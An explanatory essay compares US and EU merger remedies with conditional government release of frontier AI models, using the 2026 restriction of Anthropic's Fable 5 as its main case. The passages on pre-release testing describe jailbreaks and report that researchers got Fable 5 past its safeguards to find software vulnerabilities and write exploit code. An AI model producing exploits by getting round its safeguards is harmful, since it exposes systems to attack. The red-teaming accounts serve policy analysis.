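# Merger remedies as a model for releasing AI systems on conditions

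## What a merger remedy is and why it might matter for AI

A merger remedy is a change to a deal, or a duty on the merging firms, meant to remove the harm to competition that an authority expects from the merger. Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union use remedies to allow deals they would otherwise oppose. The same method may now be useful for AI. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two new models from the AI company Anthropic, and lifted the restriction 18 days later after talks with the company. Merger authorities have decades of experience with bargains of this general kind, in which a firm may go ahead once it accepts conditions.

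In a hypothetical merger, two supermarket chains trade in 500 towns between them. In 40 of those towns, both have a store and no other grocer is nearby. A competition authority expects the merger to harm shoppers in these 40 towns, because each chain keeps its prices down partly to stop customers walking to the other, and a single owner would not have that reason. Shoppers in the other 460 towns would have the same choice as before, so the authority objects only to the merger's effect in the 40. If the chains sell one of their two stores in each of those 40 towns to a competent rival grocer, the authority drops its objection and the merger can proceed.

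The remedy depends on that account of the harm. Because the account covers 40 named towns, the authority knows which stores to ask for and can later check prices in those towns to see whether the sale worked. It could do neither if it could say only that the merged chain would be too big.

After its review, the authority can clear the deal as it stands, clear it with a remedy, or try to stop it. In the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department share merger review, stopping a deal means litigation. The FTC's *Reporter Resources*, an archived guide for journalists, says the agency can close the investigation, enter a consent agreement with the companies, ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, or file an administrative complaint. The Justice Department's equivalent of a consent agreement is a consent decree, which becomes the judgment of a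 court. In Europe, the European Commission can prohibit a merger by its own decision. A Commission factsheet (2021) describes remedies there as "commitments", which are modifications that the companies propose and that would guarantee continued competition.

### Why the bargaining comes before closing

None of this would work well if the chains could merge before negotiating. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which Congress passed in 1976, requires the parties to large deals to notify both US agencies. The FTC explains that they may not close the deal until a waiting period has passed or the government has ended it early. The wait is usually 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers and certain bankruptcy sales, according to an FTC guide (2024). Most deals go no further than this initial review. If the agency sees a problem, it issues a "second request" for documents and data. It then normally has 30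 more days after the companies have substantially complied, according to the FTC's *Merger Review*. The two sides can also agree on a different timetable.

European law is similar. If a deal is large enough to fall under the EU Merger Regulation, the parties must notify the European Commission. They may not carry out the merger until the Commission has declared it compatible with the common market or the law presumes that it is (European Commission, 2021). The first phase of review lasts 25 working days (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, *Merger Control 2025*, 2025), plus another ten if the parties offer remedies.

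The wait is meant to let the agencies investigate a deal and, if necessary, challenge it before it closes, according to *Merger Antitrust Law*, a set of Georgetown University lecture slides (Collins, 2024). A year after closing, the merged supermarket chain might have shut duplicate stores, combined its warehouses and let one of its two buying teams go. A judge who then wanted to restore the old competitor would have to rebuild it from parts of the merged company. Before closing, both chains still exist, so blocking the deal keeps them separate.

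Waiting also gives each side a reason to settle. The chains want the 460 towns and lose money while the deal is pending, so giving up 40 stores may seem a small loss. By settling, the authority avoids a court case it could lose. It also cannot delay the deal indefinitely, because in the United States the waiting period expires, and an agency that still objects must then sue or already have an agreement.

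### Structural and conduct remedies

The sale of the 40 stores is a structural remedy, one that changes who owns what. The usual form is a divestiture, the sale of a business or assets to a buyer that is meant to compete with the merged firm.

A conduct remedy (Europeans say "behavioural") is a continuing duty to act or not act in a certain way. Suppose that one of the chains also owns the only wholesale depot that supplies a region's corner shops. The merged company might raise its prices to those shops to drive their customers into its own stores. The authority could require it to keep supplying them for ten years on the terms its own stores get. The company would still own the depot and have a motive to favor its own stores, so someone would have to check its invoices for those ten years. After a store sale, the new grocer competes because it profits from doing so.

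A duty to keep a safety filter running on an AI model would be a conduct remedy in this sense and, like other conduct remedies, would need somebody to keep checking compliance.

### What it means to release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a Washington advocacy and research group, points out that a model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones have appeared. The group counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading American developers, and names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese companies working on such models.

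Companies release these models in two ways. Most leading American models stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. Users send prompts over the internet and get answers, but as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, they never see the model's weights. These are the numerical parameters that the model learned in training, and together with its architecture they make up the whole working system. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies or control what people do with them.

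Anthropic's June episode shows how much control remains when a company hosts its model. The government's order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company announced the same day that it was shutting off both models for every customer. The public model came back on July 1 with a new filter. Neither step would have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights. Publishing weights is like closing a merger in this respect, and a government that wants conditions on an open release has to obtain them beforehand. With a hosted model it can still act later, although that would not undo any harm users had already done.

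### Testing before release

In a merger review, the authority predicts harm from store locations, prices and customers' habits. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do, usually on tasks that would be dangerous if misused. Testers might ask the model to find flaws in software or solve chemistry problems relevant to weapons, then score the results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale AI published one such test, DualChem, in October 2026 to help US agencies judge the risks models pose in chemistry.

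The risk of releasing a model depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that spot and block dangerous exchanges. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small group of vetted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Evaluating the underlying model alone would give the same result for both, even though the risks of releasing them differ. Testers therefore also attack the safeguards, looking for "jailbreaks", which are ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak can be narrow, unlocking one specific behavior, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them.

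Governments have set up bodies to test AI models before launch. They include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers give these bodies early access to a model, and they test what it can do, how well its safeguards hold, or both. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, several private organizations and its own teams attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before release, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

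These bodies advise and do not issue permits. Three days after the launch, the department that houses CAISI restricted the model despite its good result. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that much weaker models could do the same. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its reasoning, so the public knows this dispute mainly from Anthropic's side.

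### Whether a government can hold a release

American law has no waiting period for AI models. The closest thing to one is in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Thirty days is also the usual length of the initial waiting period for mergers. Unlike that wait, the scheme is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing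 or preclearance. Officials finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

Ten days after the president signed that order, the Commerce Department used a letter to do what he had declined to do in the order. Export law lets the department tell a company privately that a transaction needs a license. It has often sent these "is-informed" letters to chip makers about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes, but it had never sent one this broad. This letter required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use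 the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

It is doubtful that the department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 the department had treated remote use of software as not an export. It adds that a bill now before Congress would grant the authority the department assumed in its letter. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called it "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts", but has also raised the theory, which could help the government, that each answer from a model might itself be controlled "technology" if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter named the models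 and not their answers, and concludes that the letter's legal backing looks "novel and uncertain". Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that a software company with staff in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, so that case produced no ruling on the department's power.

The government has also influenced a release by request. On June 26 OpenAI gave its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and the administration agreed to a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress argues that the two episodes together amount to a licensing system in all but name, since a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic will be reluctant to refuse. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the situation more mildly, as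 ad hoc. The government's legal power over releases is weaker than its practical influence. Commerce's order had legal force, though its validity was uncertain, but it applied to a model already in use. The request to OpenAI came before release but imposed no legal duty. Another analysis at Just Security argues that a compulsory clearance scheme would need authority from an existing statute or a new one. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the Senate draft described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* is still a proposal.

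As of late 2026, no US statute expressly lets an agency hold back a frontier model while it negotiates, the way merger law holds back the two supermarket chains. Even so, the June episode ended rather like a merger settlement. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Four days later the department dropped the license requirement, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Noqta (2026), a technology site and a weak source for such a claim, adds that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic presents the commitments as partly work it was already doing and partly its own proposals, including earlier government access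 to new models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

A merger lawyer would ask where the signed text is, who checks compliance, and what a court could do about a breach, and none of this is on the public record. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided they use a transparent process set out in statute. If a legislature created such a power, the officials holding it would soon encounter models that were acceptable in some forms but not in others, much as the supermarket merger was acceptable in 460 towns. The question is then whether a government with the power to hold a release could let it proceed on negotiated, binding conditions.

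## Consent decrees and fix-it-first deals in the United States

Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide, explains that neither American agency approves mergers, so neither can approve one on conditions. The FTC can stop a merger only by litigating, according to its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). An American merger remedy is therefore the settlement of a lawsuit, and the agency often files the suit and the settlement together.

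### A Justice Department settlement, step by step

Suppose the Justice Department is reviewing the merger of the two supermarket chains. Its staff expect harm in 40 towns, and to avoid a trial, the chains offer to sell a store in each. The staff should not accept at once. Under the department's *Merger Remedies Manual* (2020), they were to settle only when they had enough information to believe that the merger would otherwise break the law, even if the companies were willing to settle early. The department withdrew the manual in April 2022, but it is still a detailed guide to how a settlement works, and the statute behind the court stages remains in force.

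The two sides then bargain over what the chains will sell, to whom and by when. They may do so under a timing agreement, in which the companies promise not to close the merger before a certain date. In July 2026 the department introduced a new model agreement, meant to focus investigations on the key issues early, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*. Under the manual, the department preferred the chains to sell a business that already ran on its own, with its staff, customer lists and computer systems. It would worry about an offer of 25 stores from one company and 15 from the other, because those stores had never worked together.

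Once the two sides agree, the department files three documents with a federal district court, which Collins lists in his lecture slides. The complaint alleges that the merger as first planned would violate antitrust law, and it opens the case in which the court can enter a judgment. The proposed final judgment sets out the remedy and becomes the consent decree if the judge signs it. The competitive impact statement explains the settlement to the public. Under the Tunney Act, a 1974 law now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, this statement must describe the alleged violation, the effect the department expects the remedy to have on competition, and the alternatives the department actually considered.

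The companies also agree to a hold-separate order, which the court can enter long before it rules on the settlement. The order requires the merged company to run the 40 stores as an independent business until the buyer takes over, and a related clause requires it to preserve the stores' value and goodwill. But the manual warned that the stores' managers are unlikely to compete hard against the company that still owns them. Valuable employees may leave, and nobody may want to pay for new refrigerators in a store about to be sold. The department therefore treated these orders as a stopgap and normally gave companies only 60 to 90 days to complete the sale.

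The merger can now close, although the judge has not yet reviewed the settlement. The Tunney Act requires the court to wait at least 60 days before the judgment takes effect, but it doesn't require the companies to delay closing. The department has dropped its objection to the closing, and the hold-separate order protects the 40 stores in the meantime, so the chains have no reason to wait. They can even sell the stores before the judge rules. The manual said the department would not oppose this if the court knew of the plan and did not object.

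The department publishes the settlement and the impact statement in the Federal Register and puts summaries in newspapers. During the 60 days, the public can send written comments, which the department has to answer. Within ten days of the filing, each company must also disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, including any by lobbyists. The only exception is for talks that the company's lawyers in the case hold on their own with the Justice Department. This disclosure rule became a point of dispute in the department's 2025 settlement over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks.

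The judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. The Act requires the judge to consider factors such as the effect on competition, the provisions for enforcement and whether any terms are ambiguous. The judge may call witnesses, appoint experts and let outsiders take part, but does not have to hold a hearing or let anyone intervene.

Judges have generally deferred to the department. The original Act appeared to call for judges to assess each settlement afresh, but they declined to do so, according to *Mocking the Public Interest* (2012), a law review article. In 2004 Congress amended the Act to require judges to consider the listed factors, and rejected the idea that they could ask only whether a settlement would make a "mockery of the judicial function". This seems to have changed little in practice. In 2020 the manual, quoting a 2016 court decision, still described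 the judge's task as checking that the remedy was reasonably adequate for the harm alleged in the complaint. On that reading, if the department had complained about only 30 of the 40 towns, the judge would have no reason to ask about the other ten.

The early closing makes rejection even harder. If the judge refused to sign, the department could go to trial or ask for a different remedy, but the chains would already have been one company for months.

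### The Federal Trade Commission's route

The FTC's own commissioners do what a judge does in a Justice Department case. The FTC's *Decision and Order* for the software companies Synopsys and Ansys describes the steps. The staff draft a complaint and show it to the companies, which sign a consent agreement with a proposed order attached. The companies admit the facts that give the FTC jurisdiction but do not admit breaking the law. If the commissioners vote to accept the agreement, the FTC issues the complaint and publishes the agreement for 30 days of public comment. At the same time, it issues an order to maintain assets, which keeps the businesses for sale in working condition. After the comment period, the commissioners vote on whether to make the main order final. As with a Justice Department settlement, the companies can complete the merger in the meantime.

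Anyone can object in writing to a merger settlement with the Justice Department or the FTC. Objections to a Justice Department settlement reach a judge who had no part in negotiating it, while objections to an FTC settlement go to the commissioners who already accepted it.

A typical Justice Department merger decree lasted ten years, according to the manual. This is much longer than it takes to sell 40 stores, mainly because the decree also forbids the merged company to buy them back. The FTC uses similar periods. Its order on 365 Retail Markets, which supplies payment kiosks for small unattended shops in offices, includes a ten-year duty, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's newsletter, *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

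An agency can also loosen an order before it expires. In 2018 the FTC let the defense company Northrop Grumman buy Orbital ATK, the largest supplier of solid rocket motors, on condition that Northrop keep selling those motors to competing missile makers. Northrop later asked the FTC to cancel the order. In November 2026 the agency refused but narrowed the order to missile competitions that involve large motors, as the news site Newsroom America reported.

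If a company breaks a Justice Department decree, the department can ask the court to hold it in contempt. The manual called for clauses that make enforcement easier. They require the department to show only that a breach is more likely than not, let the court extend the decree once, and make the company repay the department's costs if the company loses. A rival harmed by the breach cannot enforce the decree itself. Breaching an FTC order can lead to civil penalties. The convenience-store company Couche-Tard paid $3.5 million for violating the divestiture terms of a 2018 order.

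### Fix-it-first

The Justice Department uses the term "fix-it-first remedy" for a structural solution that the companies carry out themselves and the department accepts before the merger closes. The two supermarket chains might sell the 40 stores to a new grocer in March, satisfy the department that the sale solved the problem, and merge in April. The department would then close its investigation without going to court.

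Under the manual's definition, the chains' sale of the stores would count as fix-it-first only if the department accepted it. Ferguson uses the phrase more loosely, for companies that alter a deal before they notify the agencies.

A fix-it-first deal saves time because the Tunney Act applies only when the government asks a court to enter a settlement as a judgment. Without a complaint, there is no impact statement, comment period or public-interest ruling. The department's manual nonetheless required as much relief as a court case would have produced, and staff had to look closely for ties between the seller and a buyer that the seller had picked. The companies also had to sign an agreement listing what they would sell. Unless a timing agreement already held up their merger, they also signed a "pocket decree", a finished consent decree that the department kept and would file only if they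 failed to carry out the agreement.

After a fix-it-first sale, there may be no order to enforce. Suppose the new grocer struggles and the merged chain buys 30 of the stores back two years later. The department could ask for a finding of contempt if there were a consent decree, but after a fix-it-first deal it would have to start a new investigation. For this reason, the manual ruled out fix-it-first whenever the merged company would have continuing duties, such as supplying the buyer with an important input, and warned against it when a buyback was a real prospect. The public also learns less than under a decree, because the companies do not have to disclose their lobbying and the department does not have to explain why it was satisfied.

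It is easy to confuse fix-it-first with two arrangements that do involve an order. The difference lies partly in the timing.

| Arrangement | When the companies find the buyer | When the sale takes place | Is there an order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix-it-first | Before the merger closes | Before the merger closes, or at the same time | No, unless the department has to file a pocket decree |
| Upfront buyer | Before the agency accepts the settlement | Often within days or weeks of the merger | Yes |
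| Sale after closing | After the merger closes | Normally within 60 to 90 days | Yes |

The manual called for an upfront buyer in most cases, especially if the companies were selling less than a whole business, if the assets would lose value quickly, if they were mostly intellectual property, or if few firms could run them. In such cases, an agency that allowed the merger first might later find no suitable buyer. A sale after closing was acceptable if plenty of capable firms were likely to bid. The decree would still let the department ask the court to appoint a trustee to sell the assets if the company missed its deadline.

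Agencies insist on approving the buyer because the seller's interests differ from those of its customers. The merged supermarket chain will have to compete with whoever buys the 40 stores, so it might prefer a weak grocer that offers $80 million to a strong one that offers $100 million. The manual therefore required a buyer that would not itself create a competition problem and that had the incentive, money and experience to compete in the same market. A very low price could be a warning. When the health insurer Aetna planned to sell some of its business to a smaller insurer, Molina, Molina's executives wrote in internal emails that they doubted the company could manage what it was buying. In 2017 a federal judge took the low price as further evidence of those doubts.

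### Synopsys and Ansys

The FTC's first merger settlement of the second Trump administration used an upfront buyer. Synopsys, which sells software for designing computer chips, planned a $35 billion merger with Ansys, which sells software for simulating and testing products. In May 2025 the FTC alleged that the merger would end direct competition between them in three markets: tools for designing optical devices such as lenses, tools for designing devices that send information as light, and tools that measure a chip's power consumption early in its design.

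The companies agreed to sell one side of each overlap to Keysight Technologies. Synopsys would sell its optical and photonic tools, and Ansys would sell PowerArtist, its power-analysis product. Synopsys had signed its contract with Keysight in September 2024 and Ansys in December, months before the FTC accepted the settlement. The sale had to take place no later than ten days after the merger closed.

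Software is harder to separate than supermarkets, because products share code. The FTC order therefore gave Keysight a permanent license to intellectual property that the companies used mainly in other products but also in the ones they were selling to Keysight. Keysight could also use certain Ansys technology for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. The companies would have to sell or license anything else they had kept if the FTC found within 12 months that Keysight needed it. If the commissioners rejected Keysight after the comment period, the companies would have five days to undo the sale and would have to sell to another approved buyer within 180 days of the order, with no minimum price.

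In the statement he issued with the settlement, Ferguson argued for settling some merger cases because blocking a whole merger also prevents any benefits it would bring, and because litigation is expensive and uncertain. But he said the FTC should settle only when it is confident that the result will protect competition as well as a victory in court would. It should normally insist on the sale of a standalone business, or something very close to one, to a buyer with the resources and experience to run it. The sale should include everything the business needs and leave as few ties as possible between the buyer and the merged company. Ferguson disfavored conduct remedies because they are hard to enforce and require the FTC to monitor individual companies.

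These two parts of the statement are hard to reconcile. If the FTC might lose in court, a settlement somewhat worse than a victory could still be better than suing, but Ferguson's test would seem to exclude it. The Synopsys order also left the kind of ties he wanted to avoid, since Keysight might depend on a competitor's technology for up to five years. Ferguson answered that the businesses were standalone or "as close to it as possible", and that may be the best any order can do for products that share code.

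The companies closed their merger in July 2025. Fortes (2025) reported in *US FTC's Meador slams Synopsys, Ansys for 'bad faith' merger remedy compliance* that, according to Meador, they knew at the time that they could not sell promptly to Keysight as required. The FTC commissioners approved the final order 3–0. Meador voted for it but accused the companies of "bad faith dealing" and wrote that he would also have supported seeking civil penalties. If his account is right, an upfront buyer and a ten-day deadline did not stop the companies from merging when they knew they could not sell on time. A rule requiring the sale to come first would have prevented this by delaying the merger until Keysight was able to take over.

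### From the 2020 manual to practice in 2026

Both agencies have always been free to refuse a settlement, and their willingness to accept one has changed sharply with the administration.

In its 2020 manual, the department favored divestitures and distrusted conduct remedies. It would accept a conduct remedy on its own only if the companies proved that the merger had large benefits they could not get any other way, that no structural remedy was possible, and that the conduct remedy would cure the harm completely and be enforceable. Makan Delrahim, who then led the department's Antitrust Division, summed up the philosophy by saying "antitrust is law enforcement, it's not regulation".

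Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, drew nearly the same distinction, between "enforcers" and "regulators", to defend a different policy. He preferred suing to block mergers over settling. Negotiated settlements "all but disappeared" between 2021 and 2024, according to Chambers. According to Cooley's *Trump's 2nd Term Puts Merger Remedies Back on the Table* (2025), the department entered only one public merger settlement in Kanter's time. It did so in May 2023, after suing to stop the lock maker Assa Abloy from buying a business from Spectrum Brands.

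The FTC talked the same way as the Justice Department but settled more often. Williams, Lee and Marquiss (2023) found in *Room for Agreement* that the two agencies' practice differed markedly. Ferguson counts five FTC merger settlements reached without litigation in 2021, 12 in 2022 and two in 2023. Before that, the two agencies together had averaged almost 20 consent decrees a year over two decades.

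A senior FTC official explained this reluctance in 2023, saying that earlier divestitures had not worked as well as the agency had hoped and that it had neither the resources nor the mandate to act as an "industrial planner". Ferguson has some sympathy with this view. He cites the 2015 merger of the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway, in which the buyer of the divested stores went bankrupt and the seller bought many of them back cheaply.

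When the agencies refused to negotiate remedies, companies designed their own and, if the government still sued, asked the judge to rule on the altered deal. Lawyers call this "litigating the fix". In 2022 the Justice Department lost its case against UnitedHealth because the judge found that a proposed divestiture would preserve competition. After the FTC sued to stop a purchase by Microsoft, the company signed contracts that eased the competition concern, and in 2023 the agency failed to stop the deal. Ferguson concludes that an agency that will not discuss remedies leaves the companies and the courts to decide which ones are good enough. His examples support this, but they are only a selection. Judges have also rejected inadequate fixes, as in the food distributor Sysco's failed merger of 2015, and in December 2024 the FTC persuaded a judge to block the merger of Kroger and Albertsons.

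The Synopsys settlement of May 2025 marked the change of policy. Five days later the Justice Department announced its own settlement, which required Keysight, then buying Spirent, to sell assets. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2025) described this settlement as part of the same return to settlements.

Many of the settlements since then have been conventional. Arnold & Porter describe one that closely resembles the supermarket example. Valvoline wanted to buy about 200 oil-change shops, but the FTC objected to the effect in 25 local markets, so Valvoline had to give up 45 shops to another operator. The hospital group Ascension agreed to give up surgery centers in five metropolitan areas, and the drug maker Aurobindo agreed to sell four generic drugs.

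The order on 365 Retail Markets, which the FTC made final in June 2026, went further. 365 Retail was buying Cantaloupe, which owned both a competing kiosk business and the payment software that such kiosks use. The FTC required the sale of the kiosk business to Seaga. But 365 Retail would then own software that Seaga needed and could charge too much for it, so the order also obliges 365 Retail to offer connections to its software on fair and equal terms for ten years, with a monitor to check compliance. Meador defended this as conduct relief that supports a divestiture, and said that he still strongly preferred clean sales. Other recent orders also restrict conduct, including one finalized in November 2026 that bars the gun makers Beretta and Ruger from anticompetitive entanglements after a stock purchase, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Finalizes Order Resolving Antitrust Concerns Over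 Beretta-Ruger Stock Purchase Deal* (2026).

The Justice Department, which had been willing to settle merger cases, may have become unwilling to bring them. *Merger Control 2026* (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, the head of the antitrust division, left in February 2026 and that her interim replacement served until June 29. Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official, then took over temporarily. In July, *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals* (Sisco and Nylen, 2026) reported that staff had prepared a lawsuit against the aerospace company TransDigm's $960 million purchase of Stellant, which makes radar components for the military, but that Woodward had not approved it and officials were in settlement talks with the companies. He had already turned down at least two other merger challenges, according to the reporters' unnamed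 sources. The department replied that Woodward supports litigation "when appropriate".

State attorneys general can bring their own merger cases, and they have become more active. In the first half of 2026 they took on the broadcaster Nexstar's purchase of Tegna and Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*. So a company that satisfies the federal agencies may still have to defend its merger in court.

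## Conditional clearance in the European Union

Unlike the American agencies, the European Commission can approve a merger on conditions by its own decision, without suing or asking a judge to sign. The companies and their rivals can challenge the decision in the EU courts afterwards. Because the companies have to wait for the decision before they merge, European law is the closer model for a government that wants to hold back an AI system and then allow its release on conditions.

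Over ten years, more than 99% of the European Commission's merger decisions were clearances, and about 95% of those were unconditional, according to its *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026). In 2025 it adopted 324 decisions and prohibited no mergers, according to *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*, a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Only nine deals that year needed commitments. Boyce (2025) reports in *Behavioral remedies remain out of fashion at EU merger watchdog* that all nine involved the sale of assets.

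### The companies write the offer

The European Commission tells the companies its concerns about their merger, and they reply with commitments. It cannot impose a condition that they have not offered. If their offer falls short and they do not improve it, the Commission's only option is to prohibit the merger. These rules come from the EU courts, and the Commission sets them out in its *Commission notice on remedies acceptable under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008), which lawyers call the Remedies Notice.

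The practical reason for this arrangement is that only the companies know whether the business they propose to sell could survive on its own. They therefore have to describe in detail how it runs today. But the Commission still bears the burden of proof. To prohibit the merger after the companies offer commitments, it must show that the merger would significantly impede competition even with those commitments in place.

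The merging companies make the offers, but in practice the Commission has considerable influence over the terms, because an official who explains why one offer is too small also indicates much of what the next should include. The June talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department may have worked similarly. Anthropic knew its own filters best, and by its account it proposed some of the commitments itself.

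### Phase I and Phase II

Phase I is a short first review, and most mergers go no further. If the Commission has "serious doubts" that commitments do not remove, it opens Phase II, an in-depth investigation. The companies can offer commitments in either phase. In the table, working days run from notification for Phase I and from the opening of the investigation for Phase II.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
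|---|---|---|
| Last day to offer commitments | Day 20 | Day 65 |
| Decision due if there is no offer | Day 25 | Day 90 |
| Decision due after an offer | Day 35 | Day 90 if the offer comes before day 55, otherwise day 105 |
| What the commitments must do | Clearly rule out serious doubts | Eliminate the harm that the Commission has found |

Suppose the two supermarket chains notify the European Commission of their merger. Their overlap in 40 towns would be suitable for a Phase I remedy, because the Commission can accept commitments at that stage only if the problem is easy to identify and remedy. Officials could see on a map where the two chains are the only grocers, and selling a store in each town would end the overlap. But if the chains offered stores in only 35 towns, or if officials doubted that the stores could survive without the seller's warehouse, serious doubts would remain and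 Phase II would begin.

The wholesale depot that supplies corner shops is a harder problem. Whether the merged company would raise its prices to those shops depends on how much it earns from them, where else they could buy and how many of their customers would move to its own stores. The Commission would need Phase II to find out. If its preliminary view was that the merger would do harm, it would send the companies a statement of objections, which sets out the case against them. Commitments offered in Phase II before that statement would have to remove only the serious doubts, while those offered after it would have to eliminate the harm it describes.

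A remedy in Phase I can be larger than one in Phase II. During a full investigation, the Commission might learn that a discount grocer was about to open in ten of the 40 towns, and the chains could then withdraw their offer to sell stores there. In Phase I nobody has time to find this out, so the chains have to sell a store in every town that raises a serious doubt. In exchange, they avoid an investigation that can take five months or more.

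The deadlines also keep companies from making small improvements to a weak offer until officials run out of time. If companies make an offer on or after day 55, the Commission gets 15 more working days to study it. The companies and the Commission can agree on up to 20 further days, which also move the deadline for offers. The Commission says it will accept changes after that deadline only if it can tell, without consulting the market again, that they fully and unambiguously solve the problem.

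### The market test

The Commission usually asks outsiders whether proposed commitments would work before it accepts them. The companies must supply a version of their offer that leaves out business secrets but has enough detail for others to judge it. Officials send this to rivals and customers with a list of questions, a step known as a market test. They also consult the member states, and may consult sector regulators or representatives of the employees whose jobs the remedy would affect.

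In the supermarket case, a rival grocer might reply that the 40 stores would lose money without the regional warehouse that supplies them. The chains might then add the warehouse to the sale, or agree to sell only to a grocer that already has one. After a market test, merging companies commonly add assets or staff to the package, set stricter criteria for the buyer or clarify the wording. In Phase I, the European Commission accepts little more than these limited changes, because a remedy that needs rebuilding was not a clear-cut answer.

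The people who answer have interests of their own. A grocer that hopes to buy the stores has a reason to call the package too small, since it may get more for its money. A grocer in a neighboring town might praise a weak remedy because it could raise its own prices if the merged chain did. Officials have to allow for these motives, often within a few weeks.

Still, these comments arrive while the merger is on hold and the companies have a strong reason to respond to them. In American settlements, the public usually comments after the companies have merged.

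### Conditions and obligations

The commitments become binding when the Commission attaches them to its clearance decision. Some become conditions and others obligations, and the consequences of breaking them differ. A condition is the change in the market that the remedy has to achieve, such as the sale of the 40 stores. An obligation is a step towards that change, such as appointing a trustee who can sell the stores if the chains fail to.

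If the chains broke an obligation, their clearance would stay in force until the Commission revoked it under Article 6(3) of the Merger Regulation for a Phase I decision or Article 8(6) for a Phase II decision. If they broke a condition, by missing the deadline for the sale or by buying the stores back, the clearance would no longer apply. The Commission could then order temporary measures to protect competition under Article 8(5)(b) and take a new decision on the merger under Article 8(7). It could also order the companies to undo the merger under Article 8(4)(b) if a Phase II decision had found that the merger would be unlawful without the condition.

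The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its total turnover for either kind of breach, under Article 14(2) of the Merger Regulation (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004*, 2004). To enforce an obligation, it can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each working day of delay, under Article 15(1). A chain with annual sales of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €2 billion, plus about €2.7 million for each working day that it failed to appoint the trustee.

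A government could divide the terms of an AI release in the same way, for example by making a working safety filter a condition and a monthly report on the filter an obligation. A developer that switched the filter off would immediately lose its approval, while one that sent its report late would keep its approval unless the government withdrew it. Automatic loss of approval works well for a store sale because everyone can see whether the stores were sold on time. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests is harder to judge, so the condition would have to state how much failure counts as a breach.

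### Fix-it-first in the European sense

In Europe, fix-it-first means that the companies sign a binding contract with a named buyer while the Commission is still reviewing the merger. The Commission then assesses the buyer and the remedy together, and its decision makes the commitments binding. The sale can take place after the decision. In the United States, the same term means solving the problem without any order.

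"Upfront buyer" also has a different meaning in Europe. The European Commission clears the merger before it knows who the buyer will be, but the companies may not complete the merger until they have signed a contract with a buyer that the Commission approves. The Synopsys and Ansys sales to Keysight had an upfront buyer in American terms, but they would count as fix-it-first in Europe because the companies signed the contracts before the FTC accepted the settlement.

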